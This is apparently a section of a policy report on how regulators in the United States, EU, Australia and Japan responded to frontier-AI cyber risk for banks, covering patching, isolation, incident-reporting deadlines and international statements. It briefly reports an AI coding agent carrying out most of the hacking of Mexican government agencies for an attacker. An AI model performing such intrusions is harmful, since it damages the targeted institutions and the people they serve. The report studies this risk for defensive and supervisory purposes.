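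Verizon's figures support the sceptics on old flaws but not on passwords, which were how attackers first got in for only 13% of breaches. However, that percentage doesn't count passwords used later in an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites CrowdStrike's finding that the vast majority of attacks it detected involved no malicious software. The intruders moved through systems by authorised routes, as an employee would. An attacker might get in through an unpatched flaw and then use stolen passwords, so a bank has to deal with both.

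Those who disagree with the sceptics argue that AI makes the old methods easier and faster. According to CrowdStrike, the average time criminals took to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The company also reported that activity by attackers who used AI rose 89% from 2024. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figures don't show how much of the speed came from AI.

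A more concrete example is the break-ins at Mexican government agencies, where Claude Code carried out an estimated 75% of the remote hacking for a single attacker. It is now less safe for a bank to assume that few criminals have the time to study its particular systems.

Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and published flaws than to look for zero-days. In one example they give, an AI agent built by a security company found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a maker of remote-access tools. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were. The case shows how a defender's discovery can lead to attacks on those who are slow to patch, though it doesn't prove that the attackers used AI.

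The sceptics are therefore right that a bank should fix its known flaws and protect its passwords before it worries about a Mythos-class zero-day. But there is still reason for concern, because cheap AI helps attackers most against organisations that have neglected these basics.

### Who gains, according to the BIS and the IMF

AI may give attackers a cost advantage, and Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the BIS, point out that defenders may also have to spend more on computing power as attacks become cheaper and more frequent. But they think whether attackers gain a lasting advantage depends on who gets the best models, who can afford to run them, and what incentives each side has.

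Data from Aldasoro and colleagues show that defenders are responding. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Across all software, researchers reported about 7 critical flaws a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that this count also depends on how much software exists and how many people study it.

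Whether faster patching favours defenders in the end depends partly on how many flaws are left. If developers eventually fix flaws faster than they introduce them, each search will find fewer and attackers will have fewer ways in. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether that will happen, since a better model may find flaws that its predecessor missed. In November, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws in Firefox as the previous version of Mythos had, which suggests that even well-searched software still contains undiscovered flaws.

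Investors reacted as if AI would replace some existing defences. Shares in several cyber security companies fell sharply after the April announcement, even though greater cyber risk might increase demand for their products. Aldasoro and colleagues note a more hopeful explanation, that banks might need fewer outside products because the new models improve the banks' own defences.

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF are more concerned about scale than about new kinds of attack, because one flaw in shared software could expose many banks within a short period. They cite two accidental failures as evidence that technical problems can spread into core markets: an outage in the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023.

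They also expect the harm to fall unevenly. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same global software as banks elsewhere, but often have fewer specialists to install patches. They also rely more on small suppliers that write custom programs and fix them slowly. AI may be less effective against such unusual software, but this gives little protection once an attacker has a copy of the code.

Both institutions therefore support faster patching but do not rely on it alone. Adrian and colleagues say that a "more fundamental overhaul of defensive frameworks" may be needed in the medium term.

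### Protection that doesn't depend on a patch

Isolation limits the damage from a flaw that nobody has fixed. A bank can divide its network, as the ECB suggested, and can also adopt a "zero-trust" design, which checks every user and device at each step instead of trusting those already inside. Adrian and colleagues recommend these measures but acknowledge that they can be expensive and difficult to introduce. The measures also work against zero-days and stolen passwords.

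Isolation can also allow time for testing. Suppose the hypothetical bank protected its payment system with a virtual patch that stopped nine out of ten attempted break-ins. The expected loss from testing the actual patch before installing it would fall from about €2 million to €220,000, close to the expected loss from installing it immediately.

Faster patching does not protect old software that will never get another patch. Replacing that software can take years and can itself cause failures, so a bank usually needs to isolate it first.

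Recovery matters because some attacks will succeed. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for large financial firms, which argues that authorities should accept more planned downtime for patching as a sign of responsible security. This would help a bank that needs an hour offline to install an urgent fix, though the industry has an interest in more lenient treatment of outages. AI can also speed up recovery. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

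Adrian and colleagues want authorities to test the financial consequences of an attack along with the technical ones. A bank that restores its computers within a day might still run short of cash if worried customers withdraw their money before then. A central bank's emergency plans should therefore cover how it would lend during a cyber attack.

Duties on software makers would address the problem near its source, since one good patch from the maker can protect thousands of customers. But the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will not require security updates until December 2027, and America's Gold Eagle is voluntary. Even a strict duty would not create more maintainers for volunteer projects, where the Anthropic backlog is concentrated. Giving those projects money and skilled people would probably help banks more than sending banks another letter urging them to patch faster.

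### Attacks on financial firms since April

As of early December, no public source seems to have documented a successful attack on a financial firm carried out mainly by a frontier model. In their September review, Crisanto and colleagues describe two real intrusions carried out largely by AI. One was into the Mexican agencies, before April, and the other was into Hugging Face, which is not a financial firm.

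This absence is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions from the spring, because attackers don't announce which tools they used, and investigators often can't tell from the traces whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Aldasoro and colleagues make the same point about breach statistics, which show the type of incident more clearly than the tools behind it. Banks may also keep the details confidential or discover an intrusion only months later.

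Adrian and colleagues want firms to report incidents to supervisors promptly and in a standard form, so that authorities can spot weaknesses that several firms share. If the form also asked for any evidence of AI use and the date a patch became available, supervisors could check how many break-ins faster patching would have prevented.

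## How do the four approaches differ, and where do they work together?

Banks in the United States, the European Union, Australia and Japan received much the same advice in 2026. The four governments differed more in which other groups they tried to influence and how much pressure they applied. Only the EU has laws that place duties on banks, infrastructure operators, software makers and AI developers alike. American officials publicly asked little of banks but took the most drastic step against an AI company.

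| | United States | European Union | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Federal warnings under general security standards; advice from New York | DORA; the ECB's demand for plans | Letters from APRA and ASIC under existing duties | The FSA's nine measures under existing banking law |
| Other infrastructure | Voluntary help from CISA and Gold Eagle | NIS2 | Advice from ASD; existing law on critical infrastructure | Alerts, then common standards for 16 sectors |
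| Software makers | Voluntary work through Gold Eagle | Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 | Pressure through the firms that buy from them | An alert without penalties |
| AI developers | Voluntary tests before release; export controls | AI Act duties, with fines | No comparable duties | Seats on the FSA's working group, but no comparable duties |
| Strongest measure used | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Formal information requests to AI developers; plans from banks | Supervisors' letters with a threat of enforcement | The FSA's request; the 16-sector standards |
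| Legal force | Binding until the government lifted it | Fines behind the requests; supervisors' powers behind the plans | The letters add no law, but the standards behind them bind | The request adds no law; ministries apply the standards sector by sector |
| Deadlines for defenders | As little as three days for federal agencies; none for banks | 31 October for banks' plans; no set number of days for patches | None | About a month, as a guideline |
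| Role of industry | Volunteers flaws, fixes and models for testing | Answers to regulators; developers can sign a code | Shares lessons at roundtables and workshops | Helped draw up the measures |

For banks, the softer measures came sooner. Bessent and Powell met American bankers on the day of the Mythos announcement. APRA sent its letter 23 days after the announcement, the FSA made its request after 45 days, and the ECB demanded plans after 91. Supervisors need more time to prepare a demand they intend to enforce than to call a meeting.

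The strongest measure in each column did not necessarily protect banks the most. The American directive bound only one company and took a defensive tool away from its users. The EU's laws cover the most organisations, but their requirement that software makers supply security updates has not yet taken effect.

### Where supervisors agree

Crisanto and colleagues compared responses from 11 jurisdictions, counting Germany and Spain separately from the EU, and found that financial authorities are applying existing rules faster instead of writing new ones. Their paper, written for the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, gives their own views, not those of the BIS.

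The finding fits bank supervision in all four jurisdictions well, since supervisors relied on banks' existing duties and none created separate cyber rules for frontier AI.

Authorities elsewhere took similar steps. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to review their defences assuming that attacks would come at machine scale and speed. Canada's bank supervisor wanted boards to receive timely information about how faster threats could affect their institutions' ability to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. In Britain, a group run jointly by the Bank of England and the banking industry published voluntary guidance in June. The group expected the time available for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

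Crisanto and colleagues find that firms using AI agents need some additional controls. A firm should keep a list of its agents and a log of what they do, limit which tools and data they can reach, require a person to approve actions with serious consequences, and have a reliable way to stop an agent. The older rules were not written with the risks of AI agents in mind, but a supervisor can still demand these controls under a general duty to manage technology risk.

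The cause of the agreement probably predates Mythos. Supervisors in all four jurisdictions help write international standards and then apply them at home. In 2021 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, published principles under which banks should identify their critical operations, map what those operations depend on, and have a documented policy for patches and access. Authorities that start from the same principles are likely to give similar advice in an emergency, even without consulting one another.

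### What the agreement leaves out

Crisanto and colleagues compare what authorities asked for, but similar requests can come with very different pressure to comply. The ECB wanted a plan with names and dates, and its staff will check progress against it. APRA asked for prompt patching without requiring a plan. The ECB would probably raise delays with a bank sooner than APRA would, although both supervisors gave nearly the same advice.

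Some of the agreement is also rather general. Crisanto and colleagues cite both Australia's ASIC and the Federal Reserve as evidence that authorities want measures to be proportionate to a firm's size. The Federal Reserve's Bowman used differences in size to argue for flexibility in how banks adopt AI, while McCarthy Hockey of Australia's APRA refused to lower security expectations for small banks. Both positions are compatible with proportionality, but they could lead to different demands on a bank with 40 employees.

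Crisanto and colleagues mention the American executive order, the EU's planned evaluation capacity and the export-control directive, but their conclusion is about financial authorities. Outside finance, the four governments did not converge. Only the EU has binding duties for AI developers and software makers, and only the United States used export law against a model. Japan's standards for 16 sectors and CISA's patching deadlines are also new requirements, but neither is mainly for banks.

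Financial supervisors are converging, but it would be misleading to say the same of governments, and the differences between governments affect banks even if their supervisors agree. A bank that follows its supervisor's advice can still lose its best tool because of a decision in Washington, or wait months for a patch that no law yet requires.

### One flaw in four banks

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A security company in California uses an AI model to find a serious flaw in a file-transfer program that an American company sells worldwide. Four large banks, one each in the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, run the program on their own computers. Nobody has exploited the flaw yet, and no patch exists.

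The deadlines below are those in the rules as authorities adopted them, so a real firm would have to check for later amendments.

#### Duties when there is only a flaw

At this point, none of the four approaches legally requires the security company to tell the software's maker about the flaw. The company would normally do so anyway, following the industry's custom of private disclosure, and it could also report the flaw to Gold Eagle. Japan has a similar long-standing voluntary scheme, in which a government-backed agency receives reports and a coordination centre contacts the maker.

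The maker does not have to tell any of the four governments either, because the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. From December 2027, if the flaw is in a component someone else wrote, the maker will have to tell whoever maintains that component.

Suppose the maker now warns its customers that a patch will take two months. The four banks have different duties:

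| Bank | Must it tell its supervisor about the flaw? |
|---|---|
| American | No; the federal reporting rule applies to incidents that cause actual harm |
| German | No, but DORA lets it report a significant cyber threat voluntarily |
| Australian | Yes, within 10 business days, if the flaw leaves a material weakness in its security that it does not expect to fix in time |
| Japanese | Not under the FSA's standing instruction on incidents, which covers actual failures and attacks |

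The Australian duty comes from CPS 234, APRA's 2019 security standard. The ten days start when the bank becomes aware of the weakness. If the bank can isolate the program or block attacks with a virtual patch, the weakness may no longer be material and the duty may not apply.

This rule gives APRA a legal right that the other supervisors lack, to be told about some dangerous flaws before an attack. If several banks reported flaws in the same program, APRA could recognize the shared problem and press the maker on behalf of all of them. But the limit of ten business days made more sense in 2019, and it is a long time now that a model can write an exploit in hours.

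All four banks have a general duty to protect themselves, whether or not they must report the flaw. An American examiner could criticise a bank for leaving the program open to the internet even though the bank did not have to report the flaw.

#### Duties after a break-in

Attackers then discover the flaw and use it to break into the German bank's systems and disrupt payments. The bank now has to report the incident. The next table also gives the deadline that would apply if the attackers had chosen one of the other banks.

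| If the breached bank is | It must tell | By when | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Its main federal regulator | 36 hours after it determines that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred | Joint rule that the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC adopted in 2021 |
| German | BaFin, which passes the report to the ECB | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | DORA and its technical standards |
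| Australian | APRA | 72 hours after becoming aware of a material security incident; 24 hours if a critical operation is disrupted beyond the bank's set tolerance | CPS 234 and CPS 230 |
| Australian, if its systems count as critical infrastructure | ASD | 12 hours after becoming aware of a significant effect on the availability of a critical system; 72 hours for lesser effects | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act |
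| Japanese | FSA | Immediately on becoming aware | The FSA's supervisory guidelines |

The German bank must also send BaFin an update within 72 hours of its first notification and a final report within a month of the update.

The reporting deadlines run from different moments, so their lengths are not directly comparable. If a bank notices an intruder at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and decides at 3 p.m. that the incident is serious, its first report is due by 7 p.m. that day in Germany, by 3 a.m. on Thursday in the United States, and by 9 a.m. on Friday under the ordinary Australian deadline. But an American bank's 36 hours begin only once it determines that the incident is serious, even if that takes two days. The supervisor may never hear of an intrusion that falls below the reporting threshold.

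Japan tells banks to report "immediately", without setting a number of hours. This is stricter on paper than any of the other deadlines, but it leaves more room to argue about whether a bank was late. Core infrastructure operators also have a separate duty under the new cyber-defence law. In the United States, a 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report to CISA within 72 hours, but only once CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

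#### Who warns the other three banks?

None of these reporting rules requires the German bank to warn the American, Australian and Japanese ones. The bank reports to BaFin, and DORA then requires BaFin to pass details to the European Supervisory Authorities. Whether banks in Sydney or Tokyo find out in time depends on voluntary sharing between authorities and between banks.

The maker has the clearest duty to spread the warning. Because it sells the program in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

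The Act's definition of an exploited flaw does not depend on where the attack took place. A break-in at the Australian bank would therefore start the maker's 24-hour deadline, provided the product is on sale in the EU, and the first official warning about an attack in Sydney may be one required by European law. However, the maker must first find out about the attack. The bank's duty is to tell its supervisor, and a bank worried about lawsuits could be slow to tell its supplier unless their contract requires it.

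The developer of the AI model that found the flaw has nothing to report, because the model was used for defence. If investigators discovered that the attackers had also used a frontier model, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to consider whether the two-day or five-day reporting deadline applied.

An international bank may have to send several of these reports about one attack. If the attack also affects a New York branch of the German bank, that branch generally has 72 hours to notify New York's DFS. The bank may also have duties to customers, investors and data protection authorities. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board published FIRE, a common format for incident reports that would let a bank give different authorities the same facts in the same form. Each authority can choose whether to adopt it.

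### The G7's statement before Mythos

The gaps in the hypothetical case are international, and three groups have tried to coordinate a response. The G7 includes the United States and Japan, and the EU takes part, but Australia is not a member. Of the four, only the United States and Australia belong to the Five Eyes alliance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) includes authorities from all four.

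In a September 2025 statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the seven countries' finance ministers and central bank governors, distinguished three dangers that people often confuse. AI can help attackers, for example by automating exploits. Attackers can also target a bank's own AI, for instance by feeding it false data. And an attack that disabled a shared AI provider could harm many banks at once.

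The group gave firms questions to consider, such as whether their emergency plans covered attacks strengthened by AI. It encouraged authorities to build their own expertise and talk to developers. It also foresaw that institutions without AI specialists could be especially vulnerable, a concern the ESRB and APRA took up after April.

The experts identified most of the right problems seven months before Mythos, but did not indicate how soon those problems would become urgent. They expected AI to speed up an attacker's search of a network and did not describe a model that could find and exploit zero-days largely by itself. They also did not mention the risk that a government might cut off access to a model.

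The statement expressly "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", so a G7 bank could ignore it without breaking any rule, and its supervisor could not cite it as a standard the bank had failed to meet. It was useful because it gave officials a shared description of the problem, which may have helped them respond quickly in the spring.

### The Five Eyes warning of 22 June

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) has a much more urgent tone. Six officials signed it, one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two from the United States, representing CISA and the NSA. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and told leaders that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

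CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* noted that the agencies did not cite secret sources for this timeline. The statement offers no evidence that the agencies know more than they can publish, though readers may assume they do. Its forecast is still plausible on public evidence, since AISI also estimates that open-weight models take months to catch up.

The agencies recommended five actions: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls, and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of these was new. They addressed the advice to boards and executives rather than technical staff because replacing an old system or taking a service offline needs money and authority that a security team may not have.

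The agencies also told organisations to use AI for defence. Two of the agencies were American, and they gave this advice to allies while another part of their government was still withholding some of the best AI defences under the export-control directive.

The recommendations in the joint statement are not binding. Some of the agencies have real powers at home, and CISA used its powers that June to set patching deadlines for federal agencies, but a joint statement cannot extend those powers to a bank in Melbourne or a software maker in Toronto. The agencies also made no measurable commitments of their own, such as warning one another's banks about a shared flaw within a set time.

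The absence of the EU and Japan probably affects their access to secret information more than their access to advice. Anyone can read the statement, and the ECB referred banks to advice from the Five Eyes agencies in its July letter. But close intelligence partners may exchange details about attackers that they would not give to others. Japan and EU countries have to get such information through separate arrangements.

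### The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose members include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, discussed frontier AI at its London meeting on 1 June. It warned that patching was important but could "add to problems if rushed or poorly executed" (FSB, 2026). This warning was earlier and more balanced than much of the advice that simply told banks to hurry.

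Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August. The FSB published the letter on 31 August, when the ministers began meeting in North Carolina. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* that Bailey had earlier asked Anthropic to brief the board about Mythos.

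Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI "may" change the "speed, scale and economics" of that risk and so undermine confidence across the system. Dependence on a few technology suppliers made this more likely.

Bailey asked financial firms to patch faster and to be able to restore important systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines without trusting anything installed before the attack. This takes longer than restoring a backup, but it works when the attacker may have tampered with the operating system. He also told firms and their suppliers to prepare for many firms being disrupted at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Otherwise, a bank's recovery plan could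 depend on engineers whom every other bank also needs.

Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models "as a priority" (Financial Stability Board, 2026), going further than most financial supervisors had. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that many countries had no system for managing how companies deploy advanced models. Bailey had called in July for more international coordination on testing models before release.

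This part of Bailey's letter addresses the gap left by supervisory convergence, but most of its recipients cannot close that gap themselves, because finance ministers and central bankers rarely have authority over AI developers. The ministers can take the request back to their governments. The FSB itself promised only to look at steps "within its mandate and expertise".

#### What followed the letter

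The FSB's main publication since the letter deals with a different problem. It sets out 12 final practices for firms that adopt AI. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that Bailey introduced it, along with other reports, in a second letter to the G20 ministers before they met again on 15 October. Four of the practices concern how a firm's leaders govern AI, and eight cover the life of an AI system from design to daily use.

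Some of the FSB's practices, such as preparing AI systems for cyber attacks and managing dependence on outside AI suppliers, would help against attackers. But when the FSB published the draft in June, it said that it had not developed the practices to address the risks of frontier models and did not mean them as an international standard, according to Orrick (2026). The draft responded to a request from the American G20 presidency for a report on responsible AI adoption.

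FSB members discussed the threat again in Basel on 16 and 17 November and agreed that advanced models had increased risks to the financial system. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026) reports that they also discussed further work on operational resilience and on AI and fraud, and whether to update the board's older guidance. AI will be one of the FSB's priorities for 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. The detailed work plan is due early that year, so the FSB may not publish guidance specifically on frontier AI attacks until well over a year after the Mythos announcement.

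### What the joint bodies can compel

None of the three groups can order a bank, a software maker or an AI developer to do anything, so their members have to use their own national powers. For instance, an FSB recommendation affects an Australian bank only if APRA adopts it.

The FSB has somewhat more influence than the other two because it publishes reviews in which members check whether others have done what they agreed, which may embarrass countries that lag. Even so, members can be slow to act. The FSB issued recommendations on cryptocurrencies in 2023, and a review two years later still found serious gaps and inconsistencies, especially in the rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of ordinary money. At that pace, an agreement on AI-assisted attacks could be several generations of models out of date before most members had carried it out.

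The groups could still make progress on matters that need no new powers. Supervisors could agree to tell one another within hours when attackers exploit a flaw in software that banks in several countries use, which would fill the largest gap in the hypothetical case. They could also adopt the FIRE format together. Agreeing on access to models would be harder. Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*), but no statement from these three groups commits a government to consult its partners before it cuts off their defenders' access.
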